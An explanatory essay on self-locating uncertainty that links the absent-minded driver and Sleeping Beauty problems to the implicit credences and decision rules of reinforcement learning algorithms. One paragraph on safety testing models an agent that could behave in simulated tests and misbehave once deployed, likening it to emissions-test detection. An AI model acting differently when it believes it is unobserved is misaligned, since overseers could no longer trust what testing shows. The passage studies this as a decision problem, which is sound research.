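# Implicit self-locating credences and decision rules of reinforcement learning algorithms

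## What problem does a learner face when it cannot tell its situations apart?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The agent often cannot tell exactly which situation it is in, though much of the theory assumes that it can. Two situations that call for different actions may look the same to it, and it may have no record of which ones it has already been through. Philosophers and game theorists have long studied people in this predicament. They call it self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about where or when one is rather than about what the world is like. They ask what credence (degree of belief) such a person should give to each place she might be, and what decision rule she should then follow. A learning algorithm has no explicit answer to either question, but the actions it comes to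 prefer may be exactly those that a reasoner with a particular credence and decision rule would choose. In that sense, the algorithm contains an implicit answer to both.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He is absent-minded, and he knows that when he reaches an exit he will not be able to tell whether it is the first or the second, because he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

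Whatever he decides in the bar therefore has to be a rule for junctions in general. Let p be the probability with which he continues at a junction. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, passes the first and leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff is

U(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where U = 4/3. The driver therefore does best if he exits with probability 1/3 at each junction.

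No deterministic rule gets him that much. To reach home he has to continue once and then exit, but a deterministic rule prescribes the same action both times. Always exiting earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. Even a fair coin does better, with an expected payoff of 1.25, provided that he tosses it afresh at each junction. If he tossed it once in the bar to pick a deterministic rule for the whole trip, his expected payoff would only be an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can be strictly better only when the same indistinguishable situation can come up twice on one trip. If a choice comes up at most once on any path, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the available actions, so always taking the best action does at least as well as randomising. The driver's choice comes up twice, so his expected payoff includes a p² term and can be highest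 at a value of p between 0 and 1.

A policy judged by its expected payoff before anything has happened is an *ex ante* plan, and the optimal one is p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The optimal plan is also the natural standard for comparing learning algorithms, since the people who train them usually want to raise the average payoff per run.

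Suppose that the driver can use only deterministic rules and has sensibly planned to continue at both junctions. When he comes to a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He would now like to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew that he would come to a junction. The conflict remains if he can choose randomly. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a driver who, at a junction, holds his credence fixed and chooses a new probability of exiting for this junction and any later one. The only policy he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. By the formula above, that policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 of the plan he could have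 made in the bar.

The driver's reasoning at the junction depends on two separate beliefs, either of which might be at fault: how likely he is to be at the first junction, and what his choice here implies for his choice at the other one.

### Sleeping Beauty and two ways of counting

The question of credence has its own example, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made famous. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

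One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake up, has learned nothing relevant to how it landed. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 by considering what Beauty should think if she learned more. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday would deserve equal credence, because the coin is fair and the researchers could just as well toss it that evening. The three possibilities therefore deserve equal credence, which is 1/3 each.

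The dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that most published positions are thirder, and divides halfers into two camps. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once Beauty learns that it is Monday. Many find the second answer hard to accept, and Ackermans argues that the original version of the view is inconsistent. Double halfers answer 1/2 at both points.

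Thirding and double halfing are the two positions that game theorists have carried over to decision problems in general. Piccione and Rubinstein had defined both, under other names, three years before Elga's article, and professed no firm view about which was right. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate them in a form that suits learning agents as well. An *episode* is one run of the problem from beginning to end. The *visit frequency* of a state is the expected number of times that the agent reaches it in one episode under a given policy. *Thirding* then makes the credence in each indistinguishable state proportional to its visit frequency:

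credence in a state = its visit frequency ÷ the summed visit frequencies of all the states that look like it.

Beauty reaches each of her three possible wakings with probability 1/2. These add up to a visit frequency of 3/2, which is her expected number of wakings. Dividing 1/2 by 3/2 gives each waking a credence of 1/3. The driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability p, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p).

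*Double halfing* starts with the probabilities of whole histories, which are complete courses of events from start to finish. Each history that includes the ambiguous situation keeps its initial probability, no matter how many times the situation occurs in it. (If some histories never include the situation, the probabilities of the others are scaled up to sum to 1.) Each history's probability is then split evenly among its indistinguishable moments. For Beauty, the single awakening in the heads history gets 1/2, and the two in the tails history get 1/4 each. For the driver, the history that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p, all of which goes to the first junction. The remaining p is split equally between the two junctions, so his credence that he is at the first is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

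| Credence in | Thirding | Double halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty: heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Beauty: tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Beauty: tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Driver at first junction, p = 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Driver at first junction, p = 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Driver at first junction, p = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, where p = 1, the two ways of counting agree. This is why the driver who had resolved always to continue could get into difficulties under either one, and why the temptation to exit must have come from something other than the choice between them.

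### Two rules for choosing once awake

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* illustrates two decision rules with a case in which you and another person each choose whether to open a box. Whatever the other person does, you expect to do better by opening yours. But if you both open, you can expect to lose $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing. Suppose the other person is your clone, so you can be confident that you will both make the same choice. Causal decision theory recommends opening the box, because your act has no effect on what the clone does. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving it shut, because opening it is strong evidence that the clone opens too.

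For an agent that cannot tell some of its moments apart, the clone is the agent itself at another time. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an action by the effects of taking it once, holding fixed what the policy does at all other moments. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an action by assuming that the agent takes it at every indistinguishable moment. The driver who talked himself into exiting reasoned causally, because he compared exiting once, on a trip where he otherwise continued, with never exiting. If he had reasoned evidentially, he would have assumed that exiting here meant exiting at any junction, and therefore leaving the highway at the first one for a payoff of 0. He would have preferred to continue, and preferred a suitable random mixture of exiting and continuing even more.

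A bet that Piccione and Rubinstein describe shows why credence and decision rule have to be judged together. In the Sleeping Beauty version, Beauty is offered a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A double halfer who follows CDT values the bet at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = +$0.05 and takes it. But after tails she takes it twice, so from Sunday's point of view the policy of accepting is worth ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −$0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a sort of money pump to which double halfing exposes her, but the loss also requires CDT. A double halfer who follows EDT supposes that if she accepts now she accepts at every waking, so she values accepting at −$0.45 and declines. A thirder who follows CDT also declines, because she values the bet at ⅓ · 1.10 − ⅔ · 1 = −$0.30. Tewolde and colleagues study these last two pairings, and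 under either of them an agent that is already following the optimal *ex ante* plan finds no reason to depart from it.

### The same predicament in reinforcement learning

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes the basic model. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent receives an *observation*, what it can perceive of that state. The agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to another state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. An episode ends when the environment reaches a terminal state. The environment then returns to the starting state and a new episode begins (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from then on. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a short problem like the driver's doesn't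 need one.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the *action value* Q(s, a) as the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy thereafter. The driver gets his only reward at the end of the trip, so his return from either junction is the final payoff. At the first junction, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. At the second, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. An agent that could see which junction it was at would learn these four values, continue at the first, exit at the second, and collect 4 every time.

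*Aliasing* occurs when two or more different states give the learner the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that is trying to get from an office to a printer and is likely to land in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require opposite moves. Suppose the agent has a *memoryless policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each action from the current observation alone. If the policy is deterministic, the agent can get stuck in the hall forever, so its average time to the printer is infinite. Under the best memoryless policy, the agent in the hall goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west with probability √2 − 1, about 0.4. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, whether or not the policy can randomize, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

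In game theory, an *information set* is a collection of decision points that the player cannot distinguish, and a strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities, at every point in it. A memoryless policy is under the same constraint at an aliased observation, so the observation is an information set for an agent with such a policy. This depends on the lack of memory. An agent that kept its complete record of observations and actions could still be unsure of the state, but it could tell any two moments of an episode apart because the record would have grown in between. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent with this complete record never has a strict reason to randomise, however little it observes.

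Game theorists call an agent *absentminded* if it can return to the same information set within one episode. The driver is absentminded, and so is Beauty after tails. Beauty's uncertainty between heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday is more ordinary, because no episode contains both wakings. Tewolde and colleagues show that in a problem without absentmindedness, thirding and double halfing assign the same credences, and CDT and EDT recommend the same actions. A learner's behavior can therefore show which of these credences or decision rules it embodies only if it meets an aliased observation more than once in an episode.

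### Why an artificial agent might forget

Designers sometimes make an agent forget on purpose, even though computers can easily store what it observes. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human driver makes a major error. To act well, it has to judge how good this driver is in general, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about the driver, including earlier emergencies. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. Candidates will be reluctant to disclose their health records unless the system deletes what it learns about the people it turns down.

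Other agents act in many places at once. A content recommender may run on a large number of phones that are out of contact for a day, or thousands of users may each start a copy of the same program. One can treat the copies as a single agent that does not know in one place what it has done in another. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this reading to a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose members all follow the same instructions. Randomising can help here for the same reason as on the highway. If the operators want to find out what people like, they will learn very little from a deterministic rule that shows every user the same content.

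A third case is safety testing, in which developers test agents in simulation before deploying them. The test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from deployment and cannot remember whether it has already been tested. Tewolde and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. In the simplest such problem in their 2026 paper, misbehaving in simulation ends the episode with a payoff of 0, and once deployed the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving. With exactly one test, this is the highway problem with a different payoff at the second exit. Behaving corresponds to continuing, misbehaving to exiting, and the test to the first junction.

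Finally, an agent may be unable to use enough information to tell its situations apart. Murphy notes that under partial observability, a policy based only on the current observation is suboptimal, and that the ideal agent would act on its entire history or on a probability distribution over states computed from that history. Both are generally infeasible. A common substitute is to give the agent a window of the last few observations, which loses anything older. Another is a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a compressed summary of the past. With either substitute, the agent still cannot distinguish two moments that differ only in what the window or summary leaves out.

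### What the learner has to estimate

Learning algorithms handle aliased observations in different ways. A *value-based learner* estimates the payoff of each action at each observation and favors the actions with the highest estimates. SARSA and Q-learning, two widely used examples, revise these estimates after every step. A *policy-gradient method* directly adjusts the policy's parameters, which for the driver is just p, in the direction it estimates will raise the expected payoff.

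The credence is easiest to see in the value-based learner. It has a single entry for "exit at a junction", although exiting is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second. If experience from the first junction has weight w in the estimate and experience from the second has weight 1 − w, the entry will settle near 4(1 − w). This is what exiting would be worth to a driver whose credence in being at the first junction was w. The entry for "continue" also depends on such a weight, and on what the learner does at the second junction after continuing at the first. It therefore depends on whether the estimate holds that later behaviour fixed, as CDT does, or lets it change with the present choice, as EDT does.

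## Which credence and decision rule does averaging over visits amount to?

How much each junction counts in the driver's table of estimates depends on how the learner collects its averages. In the simplest method, the learner waits until the episode ends. Then, for each time it made an observation and took an action, it records the *complete return*, the total reward it received from that moment to the end of the episode. Its estimate for an action at an observation is the average of all the returns recorded for that pair. Textbooks call this every-visit Monte Carlo estimation, because each visit to the observation adds a record, even if there were several in one episode. This learner values actions exactly as a thirder who follows causal decision theory would.

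### What makes a credence implicit

The *rest points* of a learning algorithm are the policies at which its expected update is zero. A policy is a rest point of the averaging learner if, once the returns it produces are averaged, every action it uses has an estimate at least as high as any other action's. Decision theorists have a matching concept for agents that choose by reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call a policy *ratifiable* if it uses only actions that are best by the lights of an agent that expects to follow it.

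A learner has an implicit credence and decision rule if its rest points are the policies that an agent with that credence and decision rule would ratify. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work that takes a similar approach, including *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, in which Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study value-based learners in problems where causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices.

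The claim is about where learning can stop. It does not cover whether learning does stop there, or whether a learner that favors the highest estimate can keep mixing two tied actions in steady proportions.

### How each hidden state gets its weight

Suppose that the policy stays fixed for a large number n of episodes, and that it takes each available action at least occasionally. Write N(s) for the visit frequency of state s, and π(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a at the ambiguous observation. The learner then takes a in s about n · N(s) · π(a) times, and the returns that follow average out at the action value Q(s, a). Its estimate for a pools these returns over all the states that look alike, so it approaches

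Σ N(s) π(a) Q(s, a) ÷ Σ N(s) π(a),

where both sums run over those states. The factor π(a) doesn't depend on s, because a memoryless policy cannot give an action different probabilities in states that it cannot tell apart. It therefore cancels, which leaves

Σ c(s) Q(s, a), where c(s) = N(s) ÷ (the summed visit frequencies of all the states that look like s).

The weight c(s) is the thirding credence.

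The learner's action is no evidence about which junction it was at. If the driver exits a third of the time at each junction, his exits come from the two junctions in the same proportion as his visits do. The same is true of his decisions to continue, so the table compares the two actions using the same credence. This would fail if the learner explored more at the start of an episode than later. Exits would then come disproportionately from one junction and continuations from the other, so the table's two entries would reflect different credences.

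The thirding comes from the pooling, because an episode with two visits adds two records to the average and an episode with one visit adds one. Piccione and Rubinstein motivate the formula similarly. They want the belief to equal the long-run share of visits at which someone who faces the problem repeatedly is in the state in question. They use the repetition to explain a definition, whereas the learner actually goes through the problem thousands of times and counts each visit.

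### Why the estimate is causal

The decision rule comes from the other factor, the action value Q(s, a), which is calculated as if the policy makes every later choice. Cooper and colleagues define the causal expected utility of an action in the same way. The agent draws a state according to its credences, then supposes that it takes the action there and follows its policy afterwards. The averaging learner does the same with real episodes instead of supposed ones.

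The learner draws its action afresh on every visit. The visits to the first junction at which it continues therefore do not differ systematically from its other visits there in what came before, and the same policy governs any later choices. As in a randomised trial, a difference between the average returns of two actions in a state is an effect of the actions. An evidential estimate for "continue" would have to use only trips on which the driver continues at every junction he reaches, and the average is not restricted to those trips. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise assume that the driver's random device operates independently at each junction. Cooper and colleagues, who try to recover the best plan in a wider class of problems by adjusting a causal reasoner's credences, find that they also need independent draws. A learner that drew one action per episode and repeated it would get quite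 different averages.

The driver could take his behaviour at the other junction as given, or he could expect to follow his new rule there too, as the driver who settles on exiting with probability 5/9 does. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in each assumption and think neither universally valid. The averaging learner implicitly makes the first, because every return in its records comes from a trip on which the existing policy chose at the other junction.

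Sleeping Beauty's bet is a good check, because there the later moments bring rewards of their own. At each waking, accepting wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Let q be the probability with which the learner accepts. After tails, the complete return from Monday includes Tuesday's bet, on which it loses q dollars on average. Each of the three wakings has weight 1/3, so the two entries are

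accept: ⅓ · 1.10 + ⅓ · (−1 − q) + ⅓ · (−1) = −0.30 − q/3

decline: ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ · (−q) + ⅓ · 0 = −q/3.

Declining is better by $0.30 whatever q is, and a causal thirder likewise values the bet at −$0.30. Tuesday's expected loss lowers both entries equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An evidential reasoner would count that loss only against accepting.

### The driver's table of averages

Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at each junction and makes 900 trips whose outcomes match these probabilities exactly. He exits at the first junction 300 times, for a payoff of 0, and continues 600 times. Of those 600 trips, 200 end at the second exit, for a payoff of 4, and 400 end at the motel, for a payoff of 1.

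His records for "exit" then contain 300 returns of 0 and 200 returns of 4, which average 800/500 = 1.6. His records for "continue" contain 600 returns from the first junction, which add up to 200 · 4 + 400 · 1 = 1,200, and 400 returns of 1 from the second. Their average is 1,600/1,000 = 1.6. In each set of records, three fifths of the returns come from the first junction (300 of 500, and 600 of 1,000), and 3/5 is the thirder's credence in being there. Both actions look equally good, so the averages give the driver no reason to depart from the policy that was best when he planned his trip in the bar.

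For any other p, one weights the action values by the credences 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p):

exit: [0 + p · 4] ÷ (1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p)

continue: [(4 − 3p) + p · 1] ÷ (1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

These are equal only if 4p = 4 − 2p, that is, at p = 2/3.

| Probability of continuing, p | Credence in first junction | Entry for "exit" | Entry for "continue" | Expected payoff of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
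| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4/9 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 1.19 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the top and bottom rows, the policy never takes one of the actions, so it generates no returns for that action. The entry shown is the limit as the probability of taking the action goes to zero. At p = 1, the entries are 2 for exiting and 1 for continuing, the same values that gave the driver who had resolved always to continue a reason to exit. At p = 4/9, where the policy exits with probability 5/9, the averaging learner finds continuing better by 0.92, so it would not stay at that policy.

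The credence in the second column depends on the policy in the first, so it isn't a fixed prior. A driver who continues more often reaches the second junction more often, which gives that junction more weight in his averages and makes exiting look better. If he exits more often, his records contain mostly first junctions, and continuing looks better. The two entries are equal at p = 2/3 because the credence and the action values both depend on the policy.

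At p = 2/3 both entries are 1.6, but the average payoff per trip is only 4/3. The average return per visit is higher because trips that pass the first junction enter the records twice, and only those trips earn anything. This double counting is harmless when the learner compares two actions under the same policy, since both entries contain it, but comparing whole policies by their average return per visit can pick the wrong one. For the driver, that average is 2U(p)/(1 + p), where U(p) = 4p − 3p² is the plan's expected payoff. The average is highest at p ≈ 0.53, where the expected payoff is only about 1.28. Lowering p from 2/3 to 0.53 reduces the number of visits proportionally more than the total of the returns, so the average return per visit rises even though the expected payoff falls.

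### Why the best plan always passes

The driver's result is an instance of a general theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein. They treat each arrival at a junction as a separate self, which holds the thirding credence and assumes that the self at the other junction will follow the policy no matter what this one does. They prove that when the agent follows an optimal plan, no self can gain by switching to another action. In other words, every optimal *ex ante* plan is ratifiable for a causal thirder.

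A driver who uses causal decision theory needs exactly this credence to stick to the best plan. If w is his credence in being at the first junction, then at p = 2/3 exiting is worth 4(1 − w) and continuing is worth 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. These are equal only if w = 3/5. The double halfer's credence at this policy is 2/3, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a double halfer who reasoned causally would abandon the best plan.

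For small changes to the plan, the effect of changing behaviour at both junctions is almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing it at each junction alone. This is why the theorem holds even though a causal reasoner considers changing behaviour at only one junction. Suppose the driver raises p by a small amount ε. Doing so only at the first junction would raise his expected payoff by (4 − 3p)ε. Doing so only at the second would lower it by 3pε, because he gets there with probability p and loses 3 by missing his exit. The sum is (4 − 6p)ε, which is the slope of U(p) times ε. Making both changes at once also loses him 3ε², from trips that go past both exits only because of the two changes together, but this is negligible when ε is small enough. The sum of the separate causal effects therefore shows which way to move the plan, and at the best plan no small change has a positive sum.

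Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the slope of the plan's value with respect to the probability of an action equals the visit frequency of the observation times the action's value to a causal thirder. With the probability e of exiting and the probability c of continuing as separate variables, the driver's plan is worth 4ce + c². Its slope is 4c in e and 4e + 2c in c. Substituting c = p and e = 1 − p gives 4p and 4 − 2p. Dividing these by the visit frequency, 1 + p, gives the two entries in the averaging learner's table.

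Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves the theorem in a setting much closer to reinforcement learning, with states, observations, a transition function and an agent that remembers nothing. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is Taylor's name for thirding. UDT, updateless decision theory, here means computing the best policy for the whole problem and following it. The proof shifts a little probability at one observation from an action the policy uses to a rival action. The effect on the expected payoff is the sum, over all visits to the observation, of the difference in value between the two actions in the state visited. If the rival is better on the visit-weighted average, the shift raises the payoff, so the policy wasn't optimal. Taylor notes the similarity to earlier work on learning without memory, which usually aims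 at policies that an agent can reach without knowing how its environment works.

A causal thirder would ratify a policy if and only if no slight move towards a single action raises the expected payoff to first order (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2022, restated by Cooper and colleagues). On the highway, a step towards always continuing changes the payoff at the rate (1 − p)(4 − 6p), and a step towards always exiting at the rate −p(4 − 6p). Both rates are zero at p = 2/3. At every other p one of them is positive, including at the two deterministic policies, where the rate towards continuing is 4 (p = 0) and the rate towards exiting is 2 (p = 1). The best plan is thus the only policy that the causal-thirder driver would ratify.

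In the driver's problem, the policy that meets the condition is also the best plan. In other problems, a policy can meet the condition and still earn much less than the best plan, because the condition rules out only first-order improvements from changing the policy at one observation at a time. Tewolde and colleagues identify the policies that meet the condition in general with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the planning problem, which satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained maximum but need not be maxima. Any finite problem has an optimal plan, so at least one such point always exists. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's condition to games with several players and show that it can always be met there too.

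However, an average return and a slope of the plan's value differ in scale. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example in which the agent faces a particular choice only with a small probability ε, and its planned action there is worse than the alternative by 1. The incentive to switch is 1 for an agent already facing the choice, but only ε when judged from the start of the episode. Tewolde and colleagues prefer the second standpoint for artificial agents, because they think such agents' choices should depend on the effect on the overall payoff. The averaging learner's estimates correspond to the first, because it divides by the number of visits. Its entries for the rare observation take longer to become accurate, but the gap between them still ends up at 1.

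The scale does not affect which action is best at a given observation, because the same visit frequency multiplies the value of every action there. If the policy never reaches the observation, the thirding credence is zero divided by zero, and the learner's entry keeps its initial value. Taylor avoids the division by using the visit frequencies themselves as weights, so any action passes the test at an observation that never occurs.

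### Can a table of averages have credences?

The driver's memory consists of two averages and the number of returns behind each. Nothing in it stands for the first junction, and no rule in the program multiplies a probability by a payoff. The case for attributing credences to the learner rests instead on how the averages depend on the payoffs, which can be measured without finding a belief inside the program. With the policy fixed at p = 2/3, raising the payoff of the first exit from 0 to 1 raises the average for "exit" from 1.6 to 2.2, an increase of 0.6. Raising the payoff of the second exit by 1 instead raises the average by 0.4. These sensitivities are the credences 3/5 and 2/5, and for a fixed policy they are the same whatever the payoffs. Cooper and colleagues impose the same condition on theories of self-locating belief. They allow credences to depend on the structure of the problem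 and on the policy, but not on how much the agent values the outcomes.

The learner's choices are weaker evidence of its credence and decision rule than its estimates are. Suppose that Beauty's bet pays x dollars after heads instead of $1.10. The averaging learner values accepting over declining by (x − 2)/3, so it comes to accept if x is more than 2. A double halfer who follows evidential decision theory values accepting at ½ · x − ½ · 2, which gives the same threshold. Causal thirders and evidential double halfers also both endorse p = 2/3 on the highway. Someone who saw only which bets the learner took, or how often it left the highway, could not tell which of these two pairings it embodied, let alone conclude that its credence was 1/3 whatever its decision rule. To separate the pairings, one has to look at the estimates themselves or find a problem in which the two reasoners ratify different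 policies. Tewolde and colleagues show that a causal thirder would ratify every policy that an evidential double halfer would, and in some problems others as well.

The result also doesn't settle what Beauty ought to believe. Philosophers have often tried to find the correct credence by asking which one leads to reasonable choices. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* casts doubt on this strategy because choices can have causes unrelated to beliefs. The averaging learner, for example, ends up with thirding weights because its program adds one record per visit. A double halfer can accept every step of the derivation and reply that it shows how often the learner samples each state, not how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads.

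New information also affects a driver with a credence differently from a learner that averages returns. Suppose someone tells the driver at a junction that the payoff of the second exit has dropped from 4 to 1. If his credence in being at the first junction is 3/5, he would immediately value exiting at 0.4. The learner's entry for exiting stays at 1.6 until new trips pull the average down. The learner's implicit credence describes the episodes that produced its returns and the policy it followed in them, and cannot be used to predict what it will do in a situation those episodes did not include.

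## Which changes in counting or exploring give a different pairing?

The averaging learner matches a causal thirder because it adds a record for every visit to an observation and draws its action afresh on each visit. A programmer could change either feature without changing the other. Changing how the learner counts alters its implicit credence, and changing how it explores alters its implicit decision rule.

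### One record per visit or one per episode

Suppose the learner updates only once per episode for each observation. When the episode ends, it picks one of its visits to that observation at random and records the action it took there and the return that followed. In Sleeping Beauty, half of the records then come from heads. The tails half divides evenly between Monday and Tuesday, because the learner is equally likely to pick either. The heads waking gets a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4, which are the double halfer's credences.

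The same choice arises for a program that reports a credence outright. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, scores Beauty's credence c in heads by its squared distance from the truth, so her penalty at each waking is (1 − c)² if the coin landed heads and c² if it landed tails. The expected total over all wakings is ½(1 − c)² + ½ · 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/3. If the penalties are first averaged within each run, the expected penalty is ½(1 − c)² + ½c², which is lowest at c = 1/2. A network that learned to predict the coin by minimising squared error would likewise arrive at 1/3 if trained on every waking, and at 1/2 if trained on one waking per run.

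Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should minimise Beauty's total error across wakings, and that evidential decision theorists should minimise her average error. Beauty's error at one waking does not cause an error at the other, so a causal reasoner has no reason to give it less weight when there are two wakings. For an evidential reasoner, an error at one waking is conclusive evidence of the same error at the other, so adding the two would penalise her twice for one mistake.

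Briggs illustrates a weakness of counting by episode with Titelbaum's variant of the problem. A friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. She learns nothing about the coin or the day from the colour. But a learner that observes the colour keeps separate entries for red and blue. It observes red in half of the heads runs and once in every tails run, so a third of its records for red come from heads, whether it counts visits or episodes. Irrelevant sensor noise could therefore turn a double-halfing learner into a thirding one, while a learner that counts every visit would keep the same weights. Briggs takes this instability as a reason to prefer thirding.

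### Drawing each action afresh or holding it

A learner has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. If it draws a new action at random at every visit, its estimates are causal. If it instead draws one action at the start of the episode and repeats it at every visit, its records for "accept" come only from runs in which it accepted at every waking. Those are the runs an evidential reasoner considers when deciding whether to accept.

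The learner must also credit the action with the episode's total reward. The return from Tuesday onwards leaves out Monday's bet, which an evidential reasoner would count because accepting on Tuesday is evidence that she accepted on Monday too.

Conitzer, in *Games of imperfect recall*, uses a bet that pays 11 if the coin landed heads and loses 10 at each waking if it landed tails. Suppose that the learner holds "accept" for 200 runs, half of them heads. Each heads run has one waking and a total of 11, and each tails run has two wakings and a total of −20. With one record per visit, the average is

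(100 · 11 − 200 · 20) ÷ 300 = −9.67.

With one record per run, it is

(100 · 11 − 100 · 20) ÷ 200 = −4.5.

Runs in which the learner holds "decline" earn 0. If the learner had credited each waking with only the return from that point on, Tuesday's recorded return would be −10 instead of −20, and the average over visits would be −6.33, which matches none of the four pairings.

If the learner instead draws afresh at each waking, Tuesday's expected loss lowers the entries for accepting and declining equally, as it did with the $1.10 bet, so only the single bet affects the comparison. With one record per visit, the value of accepting over declining is

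⅓ · 11 + ⅔ · (−10) = −3.

With one record per episode, it is

½ · 11 + ½ · (−10) = +0.5.

The table gives the value of accepting over declining for all four designs, and also for a bet that pays 25 on heads.

| Records | Exploration | Pairing | Heads pays 11 | Heads pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit | Afresh at each step | Thirding, CDT | −3 | +1.67 |
| Every visit | One action held, total reward | Thirding, EDT | −9.67 | −5 |
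| One random visit per episode | Afresh at each step | Double halfing, CDT | +0.5 | +7.5 |
| One random visit per episode | One action held, total reward | Double halfing, EDT | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| | | Plan judged on Sunday | −4.5 | +2.5 |

### Counting the tails wakings twice

When heads pays 11, only the causal double halfer accepts the bet, and a bookmaker can turn this mistake into a certain loss. Conitzer's slides, following an argument by Hitchcock, add a bet offered on Sunday that loses 12 on heads and wins 13 on tails. Anyone who believes the coin is fair accepts it. Together the bets cost Beauty 1 after heads (11 − 12) and 7 after tails (13 − 20). Philosophers call such a set of bets, each acceptable on its own, a Dutch book.

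The evidential thirder correctly declines the bet at 11, but she also declines it at 25, when accepting is worth 2.5 per run, because she values accepting at ⅓ · 25 + ⅔ · (−20) = −5. She counts the two wakings of a tails run twice, once in her credence of 2/3 in tails and again in the loss of 20. The corresponding learner does the same, because each tails run enters the average of its records twice, each time with the losses from both wakings.

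The pairings differ in how many times the number of wakings enters the calculation. Suppose a kind of run has probability P and N wakings, and the bet pays X at each waking. The plan is worth the sum of P · N · X over all kinds of run. A causal double halfer leaves out N and adds up P · X. An evidential double halfer gets N from the total payoff. A causal thirder gets it from the credences, which also divide the sum by the expected number of wakings, 1.5 here, so the causal thirder's −3 is the plan's −4.5 divided by 1.5. An evidential thirder gets N from both the payoff and the credences, so she adds up P · N² · X, again divided by 1.5. She treats a loss that happens twice as if it happened four times, and accepts only if heads pays more than 40, although the plan is worth following from 20 upwards.

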